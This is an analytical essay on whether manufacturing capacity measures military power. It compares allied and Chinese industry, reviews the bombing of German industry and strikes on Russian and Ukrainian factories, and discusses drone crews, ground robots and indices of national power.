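On paper, the United States and its allies are together larger than China. The manufacturing figures below are rounded from World Bank data, and the steel figures come from the World Steel Association. For the alliance, both sets cover the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Britain. The robot figures include only the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and the ship figures only South Korea and Japan.

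| Measure | China | United States and allies | Allied total as a share of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2023 | $4.7 trillion | $7 trillion | 150% |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2.03 million | 1.5 million | 75% |
| Commercial ships, 2025 (share of world tonnage) | over 53% | 38% | about 70% |
| Robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | under 130,000 | under 37% |
| Crude steel, 2024 | 1,005 million tonnes | 360 million tonnes | 36% |

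The United States and its allies lead China only in value added, which gives more weight to expensive goods. That lead matters somewhat in a war, since jet engines and missile seekers are expensive. But China leads on the measures that best reflect the ability to make simple goods in large numbers.

Even the total for value added assumes that every ally takes part fully. The United States alone produces about $2.8 trillion, which leaves it $1.9 trillion short of China. The allies in the table produce $4.2 trillion, so the two sides would be equal if

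1.9 / 4.2 ≈ 45 percent

of allied manufacturing were available for the common effort. If the Europeans stayed out of a war in the Pacific, the United States, Japan and South Korea together would have about $4.1 trillion and would still fall short of China. China might get help as well, from Russia and North Korea.

The actual figure is likely to be below 45 percent because allied armies use different weapons, while Chinese factories mostly build to one military's designs. A plant that makes one country's missile can't quickly switch to another's. The machines at Mesquite couldn't handle even a slightly different shell.

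Export rules delay arms deliveries even between friendly countries. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard anti-aircraft gun. The German company Rheinmetall set up its own production and delivered the first rounds to Ukraine in September 2023, more than a year later.

Allies also share suppliers, so their plans to expand can't all succeed at once. Japan and the United States need missile seekers from the same Boeing plant. Shell makers in several countries depend on Polish TNT, and drone makers depend on Chinese magnets. Adding up the capacity of each country's assembly plants counts the same scarce parts several times.

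European factories are relatively safe from China but far from the Pacific, and their products would need ships to get there. Korean and Japanese factories are close enough to the fighting to be useful for repairs, but they are also within easy range of Chinese missiles. Hanwha's main yard, on the island of Geoje, is less than 1,000 km from Shanghai, and South Korea also has to worry about North Korea.

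The political risk is harder to estimate. South Korea might decide to stay out of a war over Taiwan, and China can pressure it to do so. In October 2025 Beijing banned Chinese companies from dealing with five of Hanwha's American subsidiaries, then a few weeks later suspended the ban for a year. American reliability is also in question, since the Pentagon delayed delivery of Japan's Tomahawk missiles to refill its own stocks. An ally that expects to wait behind the US military has a reason to build its own weapons, which adds to allied production but also to the number of incompatible designs.

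Governments could reduce most of these losses without new technology by agreeing on common designs, approving exports and paying for second suppliers of seekers and explosives before a war. Funaiole told Congress that no senior American official was clearly in charge of shipbuilding cooperation with allies. That would be one of the cheaper problems to fix.

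## Could automated factories survive attack?

If a state's military strength depends on its factories, its enemies have a strong reason to attack them. The Allies tried this against Germany, dropping almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government team that inspected German plants and questioned officials as the country fell, found that the most damaging attacks were on the industries that supplied all the others.

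### What bombing did to German industry

German arms output kept rising until mid-1944. Raids on cities usually set production back only a few weeks, because most factories stood on the outskirts. When bombs did hit a factory, they damaged the building far more than the machine tools inside.

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt, which made the industry look like an ideal target. American bombers struck the plants on 17 August 1943, and September production fell to 35 percent of its earlier level. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but the attackers lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not return for four months. Meanwhile the Germans used up stocks, redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing and spread production over more sites. Output had recovered by autumn 1944, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential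 war production.

Aircraft plants recovered even faster. Bombers dropped 3,636 tons on them in one week of February 1944, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. Many of these aircraft never fought, partly because Germany was running out of fuel and trained pilots.

The fuel came mainly from synthetic oil plants, which were too large and complex to break up and move. Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work repairing, rebuilding and dispersing them, but the bombers kept attacking.

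| | Before the main attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fuel, tons a month | 316,000 | 17,000 (September 1944) |
| Nitrogen, tons a month | 75,000 | 20,000 (end of 1944) |
| Steel, tons a month | 2,570,000 | 1,000,000 (December 1944) |
| Railway wagons loaded a week | 900,000 | 214,000 (early March 1945) |

About a third of the fall in steel production was due to lost territory. Explosives need nitrogen, which came largely from the same plants as the fuel. Germany at first protected explosives production by diverting nitrogen from farmers. When that reserve was gone, factories filled shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

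The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow, because German industry ran on coal that arrived by rail and canal. Mierzejewski (2017), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, agrees that coal and railways were important, and adds that Allied strategists were slow to recognise this. They also overlooked electricity, believing that the German grid could easily reroute power. The Survey found that it could not, and that destroying 45 power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of Germany's generating capacity.

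### How much more might Germany have built?

The early bombing may have worked even though output rose, because output might have risen further without it. The historian Adam Tooze argues that British raids on the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel, stopped the growth of arms production in 1943. According to HistoryNet's account of his work, the raids left industry 400,000 tons of steel short each month, and steel parts for weapons became scarce. Tooze told the historian Laurence Rees that Britain then made a serious mistake by shifting its bombing to Berlin.

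The German index of arms output gives a rough idea of what was at stake. It had grown by 5.5 percent a month for 18 months before the raids, according to Davies, in *Graph(s) of the week*. Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* reports no sustained progress between July 1943 and February 1944, when the index stood at 230. Seven more months at the old rate would have taken it to

230 × 1.055⁷ ≈ 335.

On this estimate, output in February 1944 was 31 percent lower than it could have been. Germany reached 330 in July, five months late.

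That is probably close to an upper limit, because the index exaggerated earlier growth and wartime production tends to level off anyway. The Survey also put the fall in Ruhr steel output at only about 10 percent, and found that stoppages during air-raid alerts reduced output more than the damage did. That finding is compatible with Tooze's argument, since a stoppage caused by an alert is still an effect of bombing, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain.

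The historian Phillips O'Brien goes further, counting weapons that the Axis could not start building, weapons bombed in the factory and weapons lost on the way to the front. University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII* (2015) summarises his finding that the Allies destroyed over half of Axis equipment before it reached the battlefield. By 1944 the Axis was losing a quarter of its new aircraft outside combat, through poor training, fuel shortages and shoddy manufacture.

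In *World War II*, a review of O'Brien's book, Harrison (2015) supports much of this argument but thinks it underrates the fighting on land. Factories need territory, and Germany kept fighting until armies occupied its territory.

### Strikes on factories in the Ukraine war

Ukraine had made around 3,400 strikes on Russian industry by May 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *New analysis reveals scale of Ukrainian attacks on Russian industrial capacity* (2026). About 1,000 hit power lines, substations and power stations, and another 700 hit oil and gas facilities. The count comes from Telegram channels and measures reported attacks, not lost production.

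Chemical plants have become important targets too. On 14 and 26 June Ukraine hit Novomoskovsk, one of the two plants that supply Russia's explosives industry with concentrated nitric acid. UK Defence Journal (2026) reports that British intelligence found wrecked coolers, a destroyed pipeline and damage to the transformer yard of a nearby power plant, and judged it highly likely that production had suffered. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, the other plant, at Berezniki, is Russia's only source of a mixture of nitric and sulphuric acid that the industry also needs. LB.ua (2026) reported in April that attacks had damaged two of the three nitrogen units at Cherepovets. But Russia exports large amounts of fertiliser, so it has far more nitrogen to divert to explosives than Germany had.

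The Sverdlov plant in Dzerzhinsk fills bombs and makes explosives that no other Russian factory produces. Drones attacked it on 4 December for at least the third time this year, according to *One Russian plant makes explosives no other factory in the country does* (Zoria, 2026).

Chip plants may be especially hard to repair. The Ukrainian site OBOZ.UA reported that cruise missiles hit a semiconductor factory in Voronezh in June, and 24 Kanal reported an attack on another in Bryansk in July. More than 60 percent of the chip-making equipment at Element, Russia's main microelectronics group, dates from before 2000, according to CNews' *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026). Replacements for such old machines are hard to find even without sanctions.

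It is unclear how much all this has reduced weapons production. In March the head of Ukraine's centre for countering disinformation, which is not an intelligence service, said Russia had lost nearly 40 percent of its monthly missile production (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine knocked out up to 40% of Russian missiles* (2026)). In August Ukraine's deputy intelligence chief said Russia was meeting its missile plan (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track* (2026)). Russia may have repaired the damage in between, or the March figure may have been too high.

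In October, NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) reported a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia was making 110 ballistic missiles and 10,000 drones a month. If the drones are mainly Shahed types, that is about 330 a day, compared with the 404 a day that Ukraine's top commander gave in January. Attacks on factories may partly explain the difference, but bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* (2026) cited Western officials who said such strikes would only slow production, make Russia spread it out and raise its cost.

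Russia also attacks Ukrainian industry. Mukhina's *Russian strikes close plant of Ukraine's biggest aid backer* (2026) reports that strikes closed a German-owned car-wiring plant with 3,600 workers. The Polish institute OSW reported that attacks on power stations and substations in January 2026 nearly cut two regions off from the grid, and that the Zaporizhstal steelworks suspended production. Russia claims, without independent support, to have hit a maker of heavy drones in Kyiv (Sputnik, *Russia Targets Ukrainian Drone Production Facility in Overnight Attack*, 2026) and destroyed workshops making the Flamingo cruise missile (Izvestia).

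Fire Point, which makes the Flamingo, says it spreads its work over dozens of hidden sites, so losing a few workshops need not stop production. It also chose Denmark for a rocket fuel plant. Early in the war, a government programme moved hundreds of Ukrainian firms west, away from the front, and President Zelensky said in 2024 that the country was building arms plants underground. Russia has relied more on distance. Its new explosives line at Biysk is more than 1,800 miles east of Moscow, and the Modern War Institute essay describes it as beyond the reach of Ukrainian drones.

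### How often an attacker has to return

Repair times vary enormously, even between plants of the same period.

| Plant | Attacked | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Leuna, synthetic fuel | May 1944 | partial output in about 10 days |
| Hüls, synthetic rubber | June 1943 | reopened after 1 month, full output after 7 |
| Opel, trucks | August 1944 | never recovered |
| Orsk, oil refinery | August 2026 | up to 6 months (forecast) |

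The regional governor made the Orsk forecast and cited sanctions on foreign equipment as the cause (Novikov, 2026, *Ukrainian drones strike major oil refinery deep inside Russia, setting it ablaze*).

Suppose each hit closes a plant for r days, and an attacker hits it every T days. If T is longer than r, the plant loses r / T of its output. If T is shorter, it never reopens. Real attacks are less regular, because weather and air defences interfere. If hits come at random, once every T days on average, and each one restarts the repairs, the share of output lost is

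1 − e^(−r/T).

The table assumes one hit every 60 days.

| Repair time | Loss, regular hits | Loss, random hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 17% | 15% |
| 30 days | 50% | 39% |
| 60 days | 100% | 63% |
| 180 days | 100% | 95% |

The bombing of Leuna provides a rough check on the formula. The Allies attacked the plant 22 times in about a year, or once every 17 days. After the second attack, it took about five weeks to return to 75 percent of capacity. With those numbers the formula gives a loss of 88 percent, and Leuna lost 91 percent. The close match is partly luck, since the plant often ran at reduced output during repairs.

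Only the ratio of r to T matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as shooting down half the attacks. Robots could speed up repairs by clearing rubble and rebuilding around the clock, and they could keep working where a second strike might kill a human crew, but they could not shorten the wait for a part that nobody has in stock.

### An automated factory as a target

A factory with few workers needs little housing nearby, so an attacker gains little by bombing the surrounding town. It can also keep running during air-raid alerts and work without lights, though its heat and deliveries may still reveal its location. It would be easier to put underground or hide in an ordinary warehouse because few people would need meals, fresh air or a daily commute.

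Putting a factory underground protects its machines but not its supplies. Germany never moved much of its production underground, and the plants it did move often stopped when transport or services failed. An automated plant would have the same weakness and would depend even more on electricity. Large transformers would be the hardest equipment to replace because utilities order them individually. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for one at about two and a half years in 2025.

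The machines may be more fragile than those of the 1940s. German workers could often dig a lathe out of the rubble and restart it. A robot cell full of sensors and circuit boards is less likely to survive fire, dust and water from hoses. But modern attackers often use small warheads. It would take about 300,000 Shahed-type drones, carrying 50 kg each, to deliver the weight of bombs that the Allies dropped on Leuna. Most of those bombs missed, while a drone can hit a chosen building. Even so, 50 kg of explosive is much better at wrecking a cooler or a pipeline than a heavy press.

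Cyberattacks can stop a factory without damaging anything. In 2025 one halted production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit, estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion. In 2022 an attack on a single supplier stopped all 14 of Toyota's Japanese plants for a day. Other attacks destroy machines. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, broke roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while operators' screens showed normal readings.

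When hackers locked the computers of the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, employees kept many of its plants running by hand. A factory without workers could not do this. It could run on local computers with no outside connection, which would keep out most attackers and remove the need for data links. But the owner would then lose some of the benefit of sending every robot the same improvement at once, and malware could still get in, as Stuxnet probably did on a USB stick.

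### One large plant or ten small ones?

Suppose a budget buys either one plant making 1,000 drones a month or ten small plants making a combined 833, because small plants cost 20 percent more per drone. Each hit closes one plant for a month.

| Hits | Output a month, one plant | Output a month, ten plants |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 833 |
| one every 6 months | 833 | 819 |
| one every 3 months | 667 | 806 |
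| one a month | 0 | 750 |

The small plants do better if the enemy lands a hit more often than about once every five and a half months. If the small plants cost twice as much per drone, they do better only when hits come more often than once every two months. Easier air defence would further favour one large site. Small sites, however, are harder to find.

Automation should lower the cost of spreading production across small plants. Small plants usually cost more to run because each needs its own skilled staff and managers, but robots at different plants can share software. If they do, one cyberattack could close all the plants.

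Dispersal works only if the sites fail independently. Ten workshops that draw power from one substation, or get their explosive from one factory, can all be stopped by one strike. German dispersal had a similar flaw, since moving parts between scattered plants put more strain on railways that the Allies were bombing.

### What an attacker would choose

An attacker gains most from a site that supplies much of the enemy's output, takes a long time to repair and makes something that customers hold little of. If the repair takes longer than stocks last, a rough measure of the damage is

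share of national output that depends on the site × (repair time − time that stocks last).

If a country had 160 equal drone workshops and nobody held any stocks, closing one workshop for a month would lose 1/160 of a month's national output. Now suppose half of all munitions depended on one chemical plant, whose customers had three months of stock. Closing that plant for six months would halt half of munitions production for three months, a loss of one and a half months' output, or 240 times as much. The best targets are therefore large transformers, nitric acid and explosives plants, rocket motor plants and chip factories. Final assembly is among the least valuable targets, although it is the part that robots would expand most easily.

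The cheapest defences are spare transformers, second suppliers and several months' stock of the parts that are slowest to replace, all of which a government has to pay for before the war. Russia can also put plants thousands of kilometres from the front, while Taiwan, South Korea and Israel could do so only in an ally's territory.

Two industrial states within range of each other would each have a reason to strike first, because shutting down enemy factories early would reduce the number of missiles and drones fired back. The side with more stockpiled weapons could hold down the output of a rival with better factories. This is a serious problem for Binder's small automated country that outguns a large one. Its robots might produce more than its neighbour's whole workforce, but if their power came through a dozen substations, the neighbour could stop most of them by landing a few dozen missiles.

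## What would an automated military still need people for?

Ukraine built at least 4 million drones in 2025 and still does not have enough infantry. Its frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they are meant to have, and some have 30 percent, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). In some places, no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 km of front. Analysts put the army's total shortfall at 300,000 people. Drones help so few soldiers hold so much ground, but drones need crews and can't do some infantry jobs.

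### Who stands behind a drone

An FPV drone pilot rarely works alone. RSI Europe, a drone maker that also trains crews, describes a core team of three. The pilot flies, while a navigator watches video from a reconnaissance drone and tells the pilot where to go. An explosives engineer fits the warhead, often outside cover. If the team uses a second drone to relay the radio signal, it needs another pilot, and a team that moves around needs a driver. A separate reconnaissance team of two or three people finds the targets. That makes five to eight people, though one reconnaissance team can presumably serve several FPV crews.

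One crew can use many drones. The Kyiv Independent's *‘He’s mine’* describes a team of four near Kupiansk in December 2024 with more than 150 drones stacked in its dugout. The number of crews therefore limits how many drones an army can fly at once more than how many it can use in a year. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* estimates that Ukraine has 25,000 to 40,000 active combat pilots. The 3 million FPV drones built in 2025 come to 75 to 120 per pilot, or one every three to five days. The figure for FPV pilots is higher, because many of these pilots fly other kinds of drone, but drones were probably still scarcer than crews that year.

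Autonomy in the last stage of flight lets a drone crew hit more targets, but the crew still needs as many people. The pilot picks a target on the screen, typically from about a kilometre away, and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A crew could then hit about five times as many targets with the same number of flights. Pilots can learn to use these drones in a day or less, so an army can replace pilots faster. But somebody still has to find the target, fit the warhead and launch the drone.

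Crews shrink when one person controls several drones. Defense One (2025) describes software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian start-up, that coordinates drones in a group. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, uses software to fly its drones for the 25 minutes or more each way, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. The table's figure for large drones comes from RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*.

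| System | People needed |
|---|---|
| FPV drone, basic crew | 3–4 |
| FPV drone with relay pilot, driver and reconnaissance team | up to 8 |
| Drone mission using Swarmer's software | 3, down from 9 |
| Lasar's Group bombers | 1 pilot for up to 5 drones |
| Large military drone | up to 150–200 |

These savings are not yet typical. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, finds that each additional drone generally still requires another operator. An officer in a Ukrainian drone brigade told Oboronka, a defence outlet, that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

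### Why large drones need so many people

Taking the pilot out of the cockpit protects the pilot but does not remove the job. A large drone can stay in the air much longer than a pilot can stay alert, so people have to work in shifts. With 40-hour weeks, filling one post around the clock takes

168 / 40 = 4.2 people,

and a pilot and a camera operator together take more than eight. RUSI's total also includes maintenance and targeting crews. Most of these people can work far from the fighting, which matters to a government that fears casualties, but the state still has to recruit and train them. A fleet of 1,000 such drones could need 150,000 to 200,000 people at RUSI's upper figures, not far short of the 260,000 soldiers NATO expects of Germany.

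### Ground robots in Ukraine

Russian drones have made it too dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles near the front, so Ukraine increasingly sends wheeled or tracked robots. Its forces received nearly 15,000 in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, according to *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (Zadorozhnyy, 2025). An essay for the Modern War Institute puts the 2024 figure at only 2,000, which would mean more than sevenfold growth. By August 2026 the defence ministry had signed contracts for another 22,000 that year, according to *Machines Instead of People* (ArmyInform, 2026).

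*Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counts 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground drones in January and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports 31,398 in October. At that pace, the number of monthly missions doubles about every four and a half months. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, 95 percent of the drones' tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat.

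A typical robot carries 200 to 300 kg. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots moved more than 200 tonnes in one month, which would have taken 10,000 trips by soldiers carrying 20 kg each. Robots carrying 250 kg could do it in 800 trips, with nobody on board.

Ukraine loses many of its ground robots. The head of Tencore, a robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. At that rate, the year's 15,000 robots would have been enough for only 8 to 20 brigades. By May 2026, 230 Ukrainian units were using ground robots, so that brigade's losses were probably far above average. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. Russian drones and rough ground are the main causes. To rescue one soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, Ukraine sent seven robots and lost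 the first six. Bidochko considers those losses worthwhile because rescue teams would otherwise have had to cross the same ground.

Russia loses many ground robots too, though the count is uncertain. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 in 2026, but its General Staff lists only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Some of the robots hit may have survived.

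Ukraine has also tried to hold positions with robots. In the summer of 2025, a robot armed with a machine gun guarded an intersection for 45 days, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Its operator sat about 10 km away and fired when drones spotted Russian soldiers. A spokesperson for the corps said battery charge and ammunition always run short.

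Attacking is harder. In November 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian lines near Lyman, according to Russian sources cited in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (Defense Express). Russian drones stopped them. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) argues that the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. That is a fair point about the hardware, since 28 robots at $10,000 to $30,000 each cost less than one Patriot missile. But a larger attack would also need more operators and more radio links that Russia could jam.

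Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, said robots could cut the need for frontline infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026 and eventually by 80 percent. His corps has since claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres in an operation that relied heavily on drones and ground robots. An outside expert told Reuters that the operation was a local success that did not change the course of the war, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

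### Which jobs would stay human?

Infantry in Ukraine now holds its positions mostly by hiding in the ground. In *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (2026), Maurin, who fought near Pokrovsk as a volunteer, compares two positions from January 2025. In a large open trench that the Russians knew about, the first eight men from his platoon were out of action within a day and the next four within ten minutes. Six riflemen in two small covered holes nearby held out for ten days. Today's robots can guard a road, but they can't dig such a hole or search a cellar for enemy soldiers. A robot with human-level skill could do both. People would probably keep policing occupied territory for longer. The law of war requires an occupier to keep public order but doesn't require human police. A government may still prefer them if it wants the population to cooperate.

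One commander estimates that robots already do about 80 percent of the 3rd Army Corps's frontline supply work. This work covers only the last and most dangerous stretch of the supply route, and people still drive the trucks that bring supplies forward, load the robots and steer each one. One robot in the Lowy Institute's account spent 88.5 hours on 18 trips, about five hours each. If every mission in October took that long, steering alone would have taken nearly 800 people 200 hours each. Better robots could take over the steering and loading, since no law reserves logistics for humans.

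Repair is much less automated. Ukrainian brigades have workshops of 10 to 12 people who fix damaged robots, make spare parts and change the robots' radio frequencies when Russia finds a new way to jam them. Robots with human-level skill could do this work too, although they would also need repair.

AI has already replaced 99 percent of the human labour in some intelligence analysis of sound and text, according to CSIS. More capable systems could do nearly all intelligence desk work. Commanders may still want a person to check the evidence before an important strike, and recruiting informants depends on trust that people may not give to a machine.

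In January three Russian soldiers surrendered to a robot near Lyman, probably the first such case. Skilled robots could also do most of the work that follows a surrender, such as searching prisoners, treating their wounds and guarding them. The law still requires a person for at least one job, because under the Third Geneva Convention a commissioned officer must be in charge of every prisoner-of-war camp. No similar rule covers checkpoints or evacuations, but frightened civilians there may need a person they can argue with and who can be held responsible for mistakes.

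*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that in Ukraine, people still decide whether to use lethal force. One reason is that civilians still live near the fighting. No treaty specifically bans weapons that choose their own targets, so requiring human approval is mostly a policy choice. An army would be tempted to drop that requirement if its enemy reacted faster without it.

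Requiring a person to approve each strike would take very few people. Ukrainian drones hit more than 2 million targets by mid-November 2026, or about 6,300 a day. At five minutes per approval, that would be about 520 hours of work a day, enough for 65 people on eight-hour shifts. Careful review would take longer, but even ten times as many people would be a tiny part of an army.

### Could a warehouse robot become a soldier?

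RethinkX argues that civilian robots count as a military reserve. If so, a country with tens of millions of them would have a reserve larger than any human army in history. Armed forces have already put weapons on some robots. The US Marine Corps has tested four-legged robots with an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China showed a robot dog with a rifle at an exercise in 2024.

The war in Ukraine shows how much work it would take to make civilian robots fit for combat. Armour makes a robot heavier, hotter and more expensive, so Ukraine has mostly accepted higher losses instead. A small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree costs about $13,500. If it takes four FPV drones at $400 each to hit one, the attacker spends $1,600, about an eighth of the robot's price.

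A warehouse also has reliable wireless coverage, while at the front jamming and terrain often break the connection. Many early Ukrainian ground robots could be controlled from only 2 to 5 km away, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through the danger zone. An autonomous robot would depend less on the connection, provided its computer fitted on board. It would still have to cross mud and rubble, where a machine that works well on a flat floor near a service centre may not last long. Ukraine's purpose-built robots often break down too, which is why the workshops are so close to the front.

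Security may be the hardest problem. If one update can turn a million robots into soldiers, an enemy who gets into the update system could disable them all or turn them against their owners. A country that bought its robots from a rival would have even less reason to trust them.

Civilian robots would make poor infantry but useful support troops. They could load trucks, dig shelters and repair equipment away from the worst of the fighting, which would free people for jobs that robots can't yet do.

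### If rulers no longer need soldiers

Small and ageing countries would gain most if armies stopped needing people. Ukraine's average frontline soldier was 43 to 45 years old in 2024, and a robot force would make its shortage of young men matter much less. Binder expects a small automated country to outgun larger ones, and such a country would also benefit from not needing soldiers, at least until the larger countries automated too.

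His second prediction is that rulers could become less accountable to their own citizens. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he argues that this need has helped to make rulers accountable. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

Binder does not think this is inevitable. The machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals, and he expects the main limits to be political. Norway supports his point, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even an oil-rich dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with a loyal robot army would not face that risk. Laws on who controls the robots would therefore matter most if a country passed them while its army still depended on people.

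A rule that a human must approve every strike might prevent some unlawful killings, but a ruler could satisfy it with the loyalty of only a few hundred people, instead of hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

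## Is manufacturing capacity a good measure of military power?

Manufacturing capacity is a reasonable guide to how long a state can keep fighting another great power, but a poor guide to who will win a short war or a war between armies that differ greatly in skill. If robots replace most soldiers, the size of an army will reveal little about a state's strength, and manufacturing capacity will be the obvious measure to use instead. The standard measures of national power also disagree widely about China and the United States. One puts China's power at a tenth of America's, and another puts it at almost twice America's.

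### Measuring China and the United States

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. At market exchange rates, the American economy was 56 percent larger than China's in 2024. But a dollar buys more in China, and adjusted for prices, China's economy was about 30 percent larger. The adjusted figure is better for comparing spending on soldiers and concrete, and the market figure is better for comparing what each country can import.

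Political scientists have long used the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of six world totals. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives CINC scores from 1816 to 2022. The rounded shares below apply the same method to 2024, using figures mainly from the World Bank, the World Steel Association, the Energy Institute, IISS and SIPRI.

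| Share of world total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 17% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 53% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 27% | 15% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| Military spending | 12% | 37% |
| Average (CINC) | 23% | 12% |

Steel accounts for much of China's lead. Without steel, the averages would be 17 and 14 percent. Steel was a sensible stand-in for heavy industry when researchers designed the index in the 1960s, but American mills already make far more steel than the country's shell plants could use. The index also includes both total and urban population, so it counts city residents twice.

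The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks measures of total production mislead because they ignore what a country has to spend on itself. In *The Power of Nations*, he proposes measuring net resources, which are a country's assets minus its liabilities. A billion people produce a lot, but they also consume most of it, and the state has to police and care for them. Net resources are hard to calculate for past centuries, so he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a substitute.

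| Measure | China | United States | China's score as a multiple of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, market exchange rates (2024) | $18.7 trillion | $29.2 trillion | 0.6 |
| GDP, adjusted for prices (2024) | $38.2 trillion | $29.2 trillion | 1.3 |
| CINC (2024 estimate) | 23% | 12% | 1.9 |
| Beckley's index, market exchange rates | 249 | 2,505 | 0.1 |
| Beckley's index, adjusted for prices | 1,035 | 2,505 | 0.4 |
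| Manufacturing value added (2023) | $4.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 1.7 |

Scores on Beckley's index are GDP in trillions of dollars multiplied by GDP per head in thousands of dollars. The choice of exchange rate changes the result fourfold.

Forecasts of when China will overtake the United States also depend on the measure. In *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022) found 26 scenarios in which Chinese capabilities pass American ones before 2060, most often in the early 2040s. But China is already far ahead on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

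Automation would distort Beckley's index, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head. This equals GDP squared divided by population, so a country that lost half its people while robots kept its output steady would double its score. A country of 10 million people producing $5 trillion a year would match the score of today's United States with about a sixth of its output. That high score fits Binder's small automated power, but an enemy would still face only $5 trillion worth of production.

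### The case for production

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that long wars between coalitions of great powers have usually gone to the side with the stronger economy. A better army can win the early campaigns, but the richer side survives them, then mobilises and replaces its losses faster. By the estimates he uses, the Allies produced 3.4 times as much weaponry by value as the Axis in 1943. He also warned that great powers decline when they spend so much on their armed forces that they weaken their economies.

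Aircraft, ships and the weapons that went with them made up well over half of the arms output of Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States in the Second World War. Even the largest land battles destroyed only a small part of what the factories made, so Phillips O'Brien thinks the air and sea war did more than the land battles to decide the outcome. He also counted the Axis equipment that was lost before it reached the battlefield. His work supports production as a measure of military power, but only if the measure is limited to equipment that reaches the front with fuel and a trained crew.

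The same reasoning worries American planners today. Layton, a visiting fellow at Griffith University in Australia, writes that American industry could fail to replace combat losses quickly in a long war with China, and that the American lead in technology would then shrink as the fighting went on.

Kennedy's argument holds only if the war is long. Its evidence comes from a few very large wars in which the winning coalition had more people, money and territory as well as more factories, so it can't show how much each advantage contributed.

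### Efficiency and skill

Beckley's historical cases include the wars that Britain and Japan won against Qing China, whose economy was larger than either of theirs for much of the period. Most of China's output fed its farmers, and the government could tax little of it. Beckley's index only partly accounts for this. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1890 put China's economy at about five times the size of Japan's and its income per head at about half. China's score on the index would still have been 2.7 times Japan's that year, five years before Japan defeated it.

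Stephen Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), emphasizes how armies use what they have. He argues that since 1918 troops have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups and holding reserves well behind the front. He calls these methods the modern system, and an army that has mastered them can hold off a larger one that hasn't.

In March 1918 German attackers broke through British lines with only a modest advantage in numbers, partly because the British had crowded too many troops near the front. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the defenders had, but lost hundreds of tanks and gained only a few miles. Skill decided both battles, which supports Biddle's argument. But the larger coalitions Kennedy describes had time to recover, and Germany lost both wars.

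AI could make skill matter more or less. An army takes years to teach the modern system to its soldiers, but it could copy the equivalent software to every robot in a day. If both sides had equally good software, numbers would matter more than they do now, but if only one side had such software, the gap in skill could be wider than any between human armies.

### What past wars and battles show

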